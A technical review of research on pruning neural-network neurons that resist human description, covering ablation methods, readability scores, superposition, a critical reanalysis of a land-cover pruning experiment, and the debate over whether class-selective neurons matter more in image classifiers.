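# Pruning uninterpretable neurons: effects on accuracy and robustness, and the risk of hidden capabilities

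## What pruning by interpretability means and how it is tested

Pruning by interpretability means removing the neurons that nobody can describe in human terms from a trained neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance what a given part of the network does. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. Their methods give some neurons a plausible label, such as "table lamps" or "dog heads", but give others a vague label or none.

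The claim is that hard-to-describe neurons can be removed without hurting performance, and that removing them may even improve it. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) made this claim most directly in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. They deleted such neurons from a network that classifies land cover in aerial photographs, found that accuracy stayed roughly the same, and concluded that interpretable neurons are more critical to the network. If this holds widely, engineers could make networks smaller and easier to interpret without losing performance. But if it holds only on the tests that were run, pruning may have destroyed an ability those tests didn't measure, or left one in neurons whose labels don't reveal it.

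### Neurons, pruning and ablation

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the new list on. A neuron, or unit, is one entry in that list, and its activation is that entry's value for a particular input. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, slide each small filter across the whole image, so a single filter produces a grid of values rather than one number. Bai and colleagues follow earlier work in counting the whole grid (a channel, or feature map) as one neuron.

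Pruning permanently removes weights or neurons from a trained network. Engineers mostly do it to save memory and time, and they choose what to cut using easily computed measures, such as the size of the weights, without considering what the neurons mean. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) defines pruning a neuron as setting all its incoming connections to zero. The neuron can still output a constant if it has a bias, an offset added to the weighted sum, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also zeroed the bias in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Accuracy usually drops right after pruning. Engineers then typically fine-tune the smaller network, training it for a small number of further steps to recover accuracy, as *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) explains.

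To ablate a neuron, a researcher fixes its output at a constant, so that it no longer varies with the input, and measures what the network loses. The constant is usually zero or the neuron's average activation over a data set, and the measured damage depends on this choice as well as on the neuron. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that the average did more damage than zero in networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and they used zero from then on. One possible reason is that their neurons output exactly zero for many ordinary inputs, so the later layers often receive zeros even without ablation.

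### Readable, important, influential

The claim relates two properties of a neuron, readability and importance, but people often bring in a third, attribution, without saying so. Readability is how well a short human description predicts when the neuron is active. Importance is how much ablating the neuron lowers the network's performance. Attribution is an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to some output, and it can be computed without removing the neuron.

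Integrated gradients is a common attribution method. It starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal (all zeros, say), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up how steeply the output f changes with coordinate i along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the calculation from inputs to neurons inside the model. Attribution can differ from importance when neurons are redundant. If two neurons carry the same signal and either alone is enough to determine a decision, both can receive high attribution scores even though ablating just one does not change the decision.

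Attribution scores also do not necessarily reflect how readable a neuron is. *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* (2025) ranks neurons by integrated gradients and similar methods and cuts those that contribute least. "Interpretability" in its title refers to methods for explaining predictions. The ranking does not consider whether anyone could describe the neurons, so the results are not evidence about unreadable ones. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) treats the link between attribution and readability as a hypothesis, and measures how clear the descriptions are for components that different methods select as relevant to a task. The best attribution variant gave the set with the clearest descriptions under a tight budget, and the gaps between methods narrowed under a looser one.

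Linear algebra shows that a layer's units can become less readable without any change in what the network computes. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise scenes. Each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones, and the number of distinct visual concepts that matched some single coordinate fell by 80%. If g is the rest of the original network and r is the rotated activity, then computing g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and gives exactly the original outputs. Deleting whatever is unreadable would affect the two networks very differently, although they compute the same function. The paper also concluded that training tends to settle on unusually readable axes, so the pruning claim is an empirical one about the axes that training produces.

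The measured link between interpretability and accuracy varies. Mu and Andreas's *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) compared each neuron's readability with the model's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. The correlation was 0.31 in an image classifier and −0.60 in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Mu and Andreas didn't ablate any neurons for this comparison, so it doesn't show how important each neuron is to the model. von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, found that networks with extremely low accuracy could still score high on an automated measure of readability.

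All four combinations of readable and important are possible:

| | Removal does harm | Removal does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to describe | A channel for beds in a scene classifier: recognition of bedrooms suffers (Zhou and colleagues) | Channels with the label "fishing" in a satellite-image classifier: accuracy stays the same (Bai and colleagues) |
| Hard to describe | The coordinates of the rotated AlexNet layer: together they carry everything the classifier uses (Bau and colleagues) | A dead channel, which is never active: nothing to describe and nothing to lose |

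The fishing channels may be inactive on satellite images. Bai and colleagues labelled them using ordinary photographs, and removing them left the accuracy of all ten classes unchanged to the hundredth of a point.

### Scores for readability

The oldest of the scores in this debate comes from neuroscience and measures something narrower than readability. Class selectivity is how much more a neuron responds to its favourite class than to the rest. Morcos and colleagues compute the neuron's mean activation for each class and take

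selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the mean for the top class and μ_rest the mean across all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on its top class and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. One that treats all classes alike scores 0, and so, by convention, does a dead one. The index misses a good deal that a person would find easy to describe: a wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, and its selectivity for any single class may be modest.

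Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, compares neurons with concepts directly. It needs a data set in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each of some 1,200 concepts appears. A neuron counts as active wherever its value exceeds a level that it reaches at only 0.5% of positions across the data. The score is the intersection over union of the neuron's active region M and the concept's labelled region L, summed over images:

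IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The neuron takes the label of its best-matching concept if the score passes 0.04 (some later work uses 0.05). This threshold is low. If the active region and the labelled region each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8 of them, since 8/192 is about 0.042. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects to the threshold, which is given without justification, and adds that overlap does not show whether removing the neuron would affect how the network handles the concept. Bau and colleagues partly address the concern about the threshold by noting that changing it affects how many neurons pass but not the order in which networks rank. That is reassuring for comparing networks but less so for pruning, where the threshold determines which neurons are removed.

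The list of concepts matters just as much, since a neuron that tracks something absent from the list scores badly even if its behaviour is easy to understand. Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels for neurons that people had already described. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people, compared with 37% and 82% in the first layer. People could therefore interpret many of the first-layer neurons that the method failed to label well.

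Newer methods replace the fixed list with descriptions written by language models. One model is given the inputs that activate a neuron most and describes what they have in common. A second model, or the same one again, is given only that description and predicts the neuron's behaviour on new inputs. More accurate predictions earn the description a higher score. Some tests require a predicted activation for every word, while others only require identifying which passages activate the neuron. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found GPT-4's descriptions worse than human ones. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then classifies 20 new examples per neuron, ten that activate it and ten that don't. The average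 accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Scores of this kind can reward bad descriptions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that is active for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A score based only on the pictures that activate the neuron is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", whereas intersection over union is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". The paper tests whether 18 measures can detect descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. The failures were worst for neurons that are rarely active. *Sparse Transformer* uses accuracy on an even split of active and silent examples, which is close to one of the measures that failed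 the test for overly broad descriptions.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons are hard to describe because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) give the example of a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Any single label covers only part of what such a neuron responds to and scores poorly, though two labels might cover it well. Gupta and Kumar look for these neurons by taking the 50 image patches that activate each neuron most and testing whether the patches fall into separate, nameable groups. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they found more polysemanticity in the last block of layers than in the one before. A neuron that fails a single-label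 test may therefore have two clear functions, and pruning it removes both.

Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and it can do this by giving each feature a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three features as evenly spaced directions in a plane, with some features using both neurons. The features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if few are present at once. Under superposition, deleting one neuron slightly weakens many features instead of cleanly removing one, and average accuracy may barely change. Gupta and Kumar note that polysemanticity can also come from training noise or penalties on weight size, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition.

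A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the mixing by re-expressing a layer's activity as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and they may be easier to describe than the neurons. The list can run to millions of entries, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) built a pipeline of language models to describe and score them. A researcher using an SAE can call a layer readable even though hardly any of its neurons are. However, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that two SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and that SAEs do not consistently beat simpler methods in practical use.

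### What a fair test needs

Networks tolerate a good deal of damage, so unchanged accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that the removed neurons were less important than others. Zhou and colleagues saw negligible change in accuracy on a class when they ablated a small random set of channels. A test has to show that removing uninterpretable neurons reduces accuracy less than removing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layer.

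Comparing this with random pruning can still mislead, because dead neurons are both hard to describe and harmless to remove. For example, in a layer of 100 neurons with 30 dead, a method might find no description for the 30 dead neurons and 10 live ones. Pruning those 40 removes only 10 live neurons, while pruning 40 at random removes about 28. The unreadable group will therefore look more dispensable even if readability has no bearing on how much a live neuron matters. A fairer control group would consist of neurons that are active about as often and as strongly as the unreadable ones.

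Experimenters also need to state whether they kept the readout (the classifier that turns the network's internal activity into a prediction) fixed or trained a new one after pruning. A new readout can learn to get the information that the deleted neurons supplied from the surviving ones, so steady accuracy then shows that the surviving neurons also carried that information. Only a fixed readout shows whether the original network relied on the deleted neurons. Bai and colleagues ran their experiment both ways and got much lower accuracy with the fixed readout.

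Overall accuracy hides losses in single classes. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bed channel, overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. Their network sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, so losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Losing an ability that corresponds to no class in the test doesn't lower it.

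Finally, the test should be run more than once, because the random control depends on which neurons are drawn, and the neurons judged unreadable also change between runs. In the work of Bai and colleagues, even the number of neurons to prune changed, because the language model worded its labels differently each time. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how reliable such scores are for SAE features in two language models. They rescored the same features on a fresh random draw of examples and calculated what share of the variation reflected stable differences between features, with 1 as the ideal. For the score in which a model guesses an activation for every word, the share was indistinguishable from zero or slightly below it in both models. For the score in which it picks out activating passages, the share was 0.18 and 0.07. The average scores hardly changed, so the problem would not have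 shown up in a summary table. If neuron scores are as unstable as that, deleting the least readable tenth of a layer after a single scoring pass is close to deleting a tenth at random.

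## The direct test: pruning a land-cover network by neuron descriptions

Most of the direct evidence for the pruning claim comes from one network that analyses aerial photographs. Bai and colleagues labelled its neurons automatically, deleted those they judged uninterpretable, and compared the result with deleting neurons at random. These experiments appear in the version of *Describe-and-Dissect* published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The 2024 version (Bai, Iyer and colleagues) introduced the labelling method and demonstrated it by finding a neuron that could recognise a class missing from the training data.

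### How Describe-and-Dissect labels a neuron

Describe-and-Dissect labels a neuron in three steps. In the first, the researchers run a large set of pictures through the network and record each neuron's average activation on each picture. They then crop the regions that activate the neuron most and add the crops to the set, since a neuron may respond to something that fills only a small part of a picture. They also keep the whole pictures, because a crop can lose the context. For one neuron in a classifier of everyday photographs, the crops showed only "blue", and the aquatic theme was visible only in the full pictures.

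In the second step, an image-captioning model called BLIP writes a caption for each of the images that activate the neuron most. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then removes needless detail from the captions and proposes five short labels for what most of them have in common.

The third step picks one of the five. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, draws ten pictures for each candidate label. The researchers feed all 50 pictures to the network and rank them by how strongly they activate the neuron. Each candidate takes a place r from 1 to 5 according to how high its five best pictures rank, and its score is

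score = (5 − r) · s

where s is the average similarity between the candidate's generated pictures and the images that originally activated the neuron. CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into comparable vectors, supplies the similarity. A first-placed candidate with s = 0.6 scores 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and a second-placed one with s = 0.8 scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so resemblance to the original images can make up for a weaker response. This is the only step that tests a label on new pictures.

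Crowd workers saw the ten most activating images for a neuron in a ResNet-50 that classifies ordinary photographs, and rated how well each label described them. Describe-and-Dissect's labels averaged 4.15 out of 5, against 3.67 for the best earlier method. Bai and colleagues report no such ratings for the land-cover network, whose aerial tiles look very different from ordinary photographs.

Every label also describes only the top of a neuron's activation range, whereas ablation removes all of its activity. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, from the same laboratory, tests whether most of a neuron's effect on the network comes from its very highest activations. The test involves setting the neuron to zero. If the weaker activations matter, a neuron with an excellent label can still affect the network in ways the label doesn't describe.

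### Choosing the neurons to prune

One would expect the next step to be deleting the neurons whose best label fits badly. Bai and colleagues used a different rule. They took the five candidate labels for each neuron from the second step and compared them with the candidates for every other neuron:

S(n, m) = (1/25) · Σᵢ Σⱼ L(tₙᵢ) · L(tₘⱼ)

Here tₙᵢ is the i-th candidate label for neuron n, and L turns a label into a vector using CLIP. Each neuron has five candidate labels, so two neurons give 25 label pairs, and S is the average similarity of those pairs. Bai and colleagues counted two neurons as similar if S was at least 0.8. They grouped similar neurons and pruned the ungrouped ones, whose concepts each appeared on only one neuron.

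This rule measures whether a label is shared, but a shared label isn't necessarily a good one. If exactly one neuron responded to round irrigated fields and its label described this perfectly, the rule would delete it, while keeping thirty neurons that share the label "patterned items". Bai and colleagues list "patterned items" among their failure cases, as the kind of generic label that the method falls back on when a neuron is uninterpretable or polysemantic. The rule may therefore keep some of the least readable neurons in the layer.

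Bai and colleagues based the rule on the groups in layer 2, where they found that larger groups tended to have clear concepts and small ones tended to have vague or irrelevant ones. They don't quantify this tendency, and they applied the rule to four other layers. The averaging also gives the rule some connection to readability. If GPT proposes five unrelated labels for a neuron, that neuron's average similarity to any other neuron will be low, and it will probably end up ungrouped. So the ungrouped set is likely to mix neurons that nobody could describe with neurons that have a precise role of their own, and the experiment can't separate the two.

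The similarity threshold is another problem. Elsewhere in their paper, Bai and colleagues compared the single word "depictions" with people's descriptions of 103 neurons and found an average CLIP similarity of 0.79. A meaningless label can therefore score just below 0.8, the threshold for counting two neurons as similar, and small changes in wording could move a neuron in or out of a group. The share of layer 4 to be pruned fell from 58.98% to 50.78% between two runs of the labelling.

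A different labelling model would presumably have selected different neurons. Bai and colleagues compared two labelling models on 26 output neurons, where the correct label is the class name. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 Turbo raised the average similarity between label and class name from 0.64 to 0.76. Changing the whole method can change a label completely. *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer labelling method, shows a scene-classifier neuron that was labelled "barber's chair", "musicians" and "cart" by three different methods. The labels scored 0.97, 0.66 and 0.70 for fit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone using only the second or third method might well have judged that neuron uninterpretable.

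### Accuracy with a retrained readout

The network itself comes from Jean, Azzari and colleagues (2018), in *Tile2Vec*. It is a modified ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, and it learned from aerial photographs of farmland and towns around Fresno, California, without any land-cover labels. Jean and colleagues showed it three tiles at a time: an anchor a, a neighbour n from close by, and a distant tile d. If f(x) is the network's output for tile x, called its embedding, then training reduces

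L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ − ‖f(a) − f(d)‖ + m)

The loss is zero when the distant tile's embedding is further from the anchor than the neighbour's by at least the margin m. Nearby places tend to have similar land cover, so similar land ends up with similar embeddings.

Like Jean and colleagues, Bai and colleagues used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict land cover from the embeddings. The forest learns from labelled tiles to assign each embedding to one of 27 classes, most of them specific crops or land types, taken from a US Department of Agriculture map. In the first experiment, they pruned one layer of the network at a time and trained a new forest on the pruned network's embeddings. In the second, they trained the forest once on the intact network's embeddings and used it without retraining it after pruning. The table gives the accuracy in percent for both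 experiments. The unpruned network scored 71.63%.

| Layer | Share pruned | New readout: ungrouped neurons | New readout: random neurons | Fixed readout: ungrouped neurons | Fixed readout: random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.44 | 71.07 | 69.30 | 51.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 50.00 | 71.54 | 68.96 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 26.95 | 71.75 | 70.13 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 58.98 (fixed: 50.78) | 72.04 | 69.95 | 56.0 | 49.5 |
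| 5 | 56.45 (fixed: 56.64) | 71.76 | 70.99 | 60.5 | 56.0 |

With a new readout, removing the ungrouped neurons hardly changed accuracy, even where they made up more than half of a layer. Random pruning lowered accuracy in every layer, by 0.64 to 2.67 points. The gap between the two kinds of pruning is small, at 0.77 to 2.58 points, but random pruning did worse in all five layers. If the choice of neurons made no difference and the layers were independent, all five gaps would have the same sign by chance about one time in 16. The results are some evidence that the ungrouped neurons were more dispensable than average, though Bai and colleagues don't report how many random draws each figure is based on.

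They concluded that a significant proportion of the network's neurons do not contribute to the classification, and that interpretable neurons have the more critical roles. The random column makes the first conclusion less striking. Deleting a random half of layer 2 lowered performance by only 2.67 points, so with a new readout this network can do without many neurons of any kind.

### Accuracy with a fixed readout

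The results with the fixed readout were very different. Pruning the ungrouped neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy from 71.63% to 49.5%. A forest that receives nothing from the network always predicts tomatoes, the most common class, and scores 35.96%, so the pruned network lost 62% of its advantage over that guess. Pruning the ungrouped neurons in layers 1, 4 and 5 reduced accuracy by between 11 and 21 points. Only layer 3 had little effect, with accuracy falling to 70.5%.

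These figures indicate that the ungrouped neurons contributed to signals the original forest relied on. Removing random neurons did more damage in all five layers, by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but removing the ungrouped neurons did 71 to 90% as much damage as that in four of the five. These columns alone suggest that the ungrouped neurons were somewhat less important than average.

The two experiments differ only in the readout. Bai and colleagues didn't retrain the network after pruning, so the surviving neurons computed the same things under both readouts. In layer 2, a new forest brought accuracy from 49.5% back to 71.54%, and it must have used information already in the pruned network's embeddings. Layer 5 is the simplest case because it feeds the readout directly. A forest using less than half of that layer's outputs classified land cover as well as one using all of them, so the deleted neurons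 had been carrying information that other neurons also carried.

This also means the fixed readout overstates how much information was lost. Each tree in the forest compares particular numbers in the embedding with cut-off values it learned from the intact network. Deleting neurons in layer 1 gives every later layer unfamiliar input and shifts the embedding, so many tiles land on the wrong side of a cut-off even when the classes are still separable in the embedding. Random pruning causes similar shifts, so the comparison with random neurons is more useful than the raw drop. The comparison would still favour the ungrouped neurons if they were less active than the rest, and Bai and colleagues did not match the two groups for activity.

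### The size of the improvement

Bai and colleagues write that neuron descriptions "improve the model performance". With a new readout, accuracy rose by 0.12 points in layer 3, 0.41 in layer 4 and 0.13 in layer 5. It fell by 0.56 points in layer 1 and 0.09 in layer 2. The five pruned networks have an average accuracy of 71.63%, the same as the unpruned network.

The results have no error bars, but another study gives a rough estimate of the noise. Jean and colleagues repeated their random-forest evaluation ten times with fresh draws of training labels. The standard deviation was 1.1 points with 1,000 labels and 0.3 points with 10,000. Their task had different classes and a lower accuracy, but a gain of 0.41 points is about the same size as these standard deviations.

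The number of test tiles also matters, and Bai and colleagues don't state it. The example data in *Implementation and examples for Tile2Vec*, the public code for the network, contains 1,000 labelled tiles. In a test set of that size, 0.41 points would be about four tiles. If pruning changed whether 50 of the 1,000 tiles were classified correctly, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the measured accuracy would typically move by about 0.7 points. There is weak evidence that the test set for the fixed readout was even smaller. Nine of the ten accuracies in that experiment are whole or half points, which is consistent with a set of 200 tiles, though rounding could produce the same pattern. If the set was that small, the gaps of 2.5 to 6.5 points in favour of the ungrouped neurons are also much less certain.

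So the evidence supports the claim that pruning left accuracy about the same when the readout was retrained, but not the claim that it raised accuracy.

Even the first claim concerns only average accuracy, since Bai and colleagues give no results by class for this network. Tomatoes make up about 35% of the data, while water and wetlands together make up about 0.275%, or two or three tiles in every 1,000. If pruning destroyed the network's ability to recognise water and wetlands, average accuracy would fall by at most 0.275 percentage points, which is less than the gain in layer 4.

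The selection rule makes such a loss more likely. A network trained on few examples of water may well have only one neuron for it in a given layer, and the rule deletes neurons whose concept appears only once. In layer 2, Bai and colleagues found no group of neurons that they could assign to water and wetlands, which they attribute to how little of this land cover the data contains. That may be right, but layer 2 may also have had a water neuron among the 50% that they removed.

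Land cover is also only one of the uses Jean and colleagues intended for these embeddings, which come from a network that learned to tell places apart. They trained another network the same way on satellite images of Uganda and used it to predict household spending. A neuron that doesn't help predict crops might help with a task like that, but it would appear dispensable in the land-cover test.

Bai and colleagues also did not test the pruned networks' robustness to noisy, altered or adversarial images. A redundant copy of a signal may add nothing to accuracy on clean tiles but still help when the other copy fails, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of how the pruned networks would handle poor-quality images.

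They also pruned each layer separately, so the five results near 71% don't imply that one could prune all five layers together. The neurons that compensate for a loss in layer 4 may depend on neurons that the rule would delete in layer 3. Pruning the first layer made the network 13.63% faster, which is a moderate practical benefit.

### "Fishing" and "pink/purple" neurons in a satellite classifier

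Bai and colleagues ran a second pruning experiment on a ResNet-50 trained to sort EuroSAT satellite images into ten classes. This time they chose neurons by the words in the neurons' labels. They found the most frequent words in the labels for layer 4 and deleted all the neurons whose labels shared one of those words.

"Fishing" was the most common concept. It labeled 41.65% of the layer's neurons, or about 850 of the 2,048 in a standard ResNet-50, and deleting them had no effect on any class. If these neurons had been contributing anything, deleting them would probably have changed the class of at least a few borderline images, so they are probably inactive on satellite images. Some may respond only to everyday photographs. Others may be dead, meaning they output zero for every picture, which could explain why so many have the same label. A dead neuron has no most activating images, so the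 software has to break a tie. If it breaks the tie the same way every time, hundreds of dead neurons will get the same captions and therefore much the same label. Bai and colleagues don't report how active the fishing neurons were, so this is only a guess.

Whatever the cause, the result counts against the rule they used on the Tile2Vec network. Under that rule, a label shared by 850 neurons suggests that those neurons are interpretable and useful. But here the classifier did not need any of the neurons with the most common label.

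By contrast, deleting the "pink" and "purple" neurons, 29.74% of the layer, cut average accuracy from 95.26% to 24.33%. Accuracy fell to zero on six classes: forest, herbaceous vegetation, industrial, pasture, residential, and sea or lake. It fell from 90.80% to 18.80% on permanent crops and from 96% to 62% on highways, but stayed higher on annual crops (88.33%) and rivers (76%).

Bai and colleagues interpret this as a spurious correlation, meaning that the network learned to use a cue that happens to go with a class in this data but has no real connection to it. Pink and purple do seem to have little to do with forests. But the experiment shows only that the classifier fails without these neurons. Removing them would cause the same failure if they reliably detected vegetation and buildings but had been given poor descriptions.

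The label is a weakness in the argument because it came from a mixture of satellite images and everyday photographs. A neuron that responds to purple flowers in a photograph may respond to something else in a satellite image. Even if the neurons do track colour, colour can be a legitimate cue for land cover. Showing that the cue is spurious would require breaking the link between colour and class, for instance by changing the tint of the test images, and checking whether the classifier misclassifies them. If the neurons caused those errors, deleting the neurons should improve accuracy on the altered images. Bai and colleagues do not report such a test.

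The experiment also had no random control. If the fishing neurons are silent, the pink and purple neurons make up about half of the layer's active neurons, and removing a random half of the active neurons might have been nearly as destructive.

The zero accuracies probably also exaggerate the loss. The readout, or final layer, seems not to have been retrained after pruning, since a retrained one would be unlikely to misclassify every forest. This layer adds up weighted activations for each class and picks the class with the highest total. If its weights stay fixed, deleting 600 neurons can lower the totals for six classes so much that it never picks them, even if the remaining neurons still respond differently to forests and factories. On the Tile2Vec network, a new readout recovered nearly all of the loss in a similar situation, but it is unknown whether one would have done so here.

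The conclusions from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. Pruning the first network reduced accuracy only slightly, and Bai and colleagues inferred that the deleted neurons contributed little and that the remaining interpretable ones were more critical. Deleting the pink and purple neurons from the second network reduced accuracy a great deal, and they inferred that those neurons tracked spurious cues. By the reasoning of the first experiment, the pink and purple neurons should count as critical. Pruning alone doesn't show whether a neuron is sound or spurious, because a classifier depends on both its good and bad cues.

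### Replications and related work

A limited search found no replication from 2025 or 2026, and no other experiment in which neurons were pruned for lacking an adequate description. The closest study is by Wu, Lin and Weng (Weng also worked on Describe-and-Dissect). They generated descriptions for the neurons of an audio network and pruned those that matched a particular concept, to make the network forget it. They chose these neurons because their descriptions were informative. In the land-cover field, Said, Dietlmeier and colleagues (2026) pruned three large models for satellite data in *When Less is More*, but they used a general-purpose pruning library, so their work doesn't test whether readability matters.

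Repeating the experiment with a better pruning rule would take little work. Bai and colleagues have released their code, and the trained Tile2Vec network is public. Labelling takes about 39 seconds per neuron, so a thousand neurons need roughly 11 hours on a single graphics card. One could then prune the neurons whose final labels perform worst on new images and report the accuracy for each of the 27 classes.

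## Whether interpretable neurons matter more: two ablation studies of image classifiers

Bai and colleagues' conclusion that interpretable neurons are more critical goes against one of the best-known results on the subject. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in three image classifiers and found that neurons with a clear preference for one class were no more important than the others. In a reply later that year, Zhou and colleagues agreed that this is true of accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that a single class can depend heavily on one selective neuron.

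### The claim: selective neurons are no more important

Morcos and colleagues used three networks: a small fully connected network (a perceptron) for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed each neuron's class selectivity, then ablated the neuron and measured the effect on the network's test loss, a measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence.

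Spearman's rank correlation between selectivity and importance is 1 if a more selective neuron is always more important, −1 if it is always less important, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. The correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so in the CIFAR-10 network the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. On ImageNet, ablating selective neurons did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Replacing selectivity with mutual information gave similar results. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activity reveals about the class, so it can also be high for neurons that respond to several classes.

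In a post for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. The post treats selective neurons as interpretable and the rest as confusing, which the experiment doesn't establish. The original paper more carefully notes that the team measured selectivity only for classes, and that the result may not extend to neurons selective for features. Some of the "confusing" neurons may have been good detectors of wheels or fur.

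The selectivity index is a ratio, so it also ignores how strongly a neuron responds. A neuron that averages 0 on everything except cats has a selectivity of 1 whether it averages 0.01 or 10 on cats. Setting the weaker neuron to zero may change very little. There is some sign of this problem in the CIFAR-10 network, where selective neurons tended to have smaller weights. Engineers often prune the neurons with the smallest weights because removing them is least likely to hurt accuracy. Part of the −0.428 may therefore come from weak neurons that happen to be selective.

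The choice of constant is another weak point. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their mean activation did more harm than setting them to zero, but they compared the two only on CIFAR-10. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared four ways of ablating neurons in language models and vision models, and each was the least damaging in some setting. If the constant affects how much damage an ablation does, it may also affect which neurons look important.

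Morcos and colleagues also used ablation to study memorisation. They shuffled some or all of the labels in a data set, so that a network could fit the shuffled examples only by memorising them. As they ablated more neurons, these networks lost accuracy on their training data faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the five that did best on new images also tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. The team thinks this is because memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so any given neuron is more likely to be in use. A small loss of accuracy after pruning therefore partly reflects how the network learned, whichever neurons one deletes.

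### The reply: damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues ablated neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-18, which they had trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing the bed neuron in AlexNet, their main example, hardly changed overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, every single-neuron ablation lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but more than half of them lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

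Averaging over so many classes hides these losses. Some other classes also gained slightly when a neuron was missing, without any obvious connection to what the neuron detected, and these gains offset part of the loss. This is a good explanation of the ImageNet result, which covered 1,000 classes. The reply does least to explain the CIFAR-10 result, which was the strongest negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues reported. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 50-point loss in one class would lower the average by 5 points unless other classes gained, and class-specific damage would be hard to miss.

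The largest loss in any class is a noisy measure. Places has 200 test images per class, so each image counts for half a percentage point. Suppose removing a neuron changed whether ten images in each class were classified correctly, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change in a class would typically be about 1.6 points, but the worst of 365 classes would lose nearly 5 points by chance. Losses of 15 or 50 points are far too large to be explained this way. With ImageNet's 50 test images per class and 1,000 classes, chance could produce larger losses.

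Removing several neurons at once had a greater effect. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal most reduced that class's accuracy. Removing five neurons lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the neurons on the same images they used to measure the loss, which would exaggerate the figures somewhat.

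### The correlations and the random-direction control

Zhou and colleagues then compared properties of each neuron, including class selectivity and concept alignment (the overlap score from Network Dissection), with the damage from removing it. They plotted accuracy drops as negative numbers, so the bed neuron, for instance, has an overall drop of −0.2 and a largest class drop of −23. A positive correlation between selectivity and "overall accuracy drop" therefore means that removing a more selective neuron does less harm.

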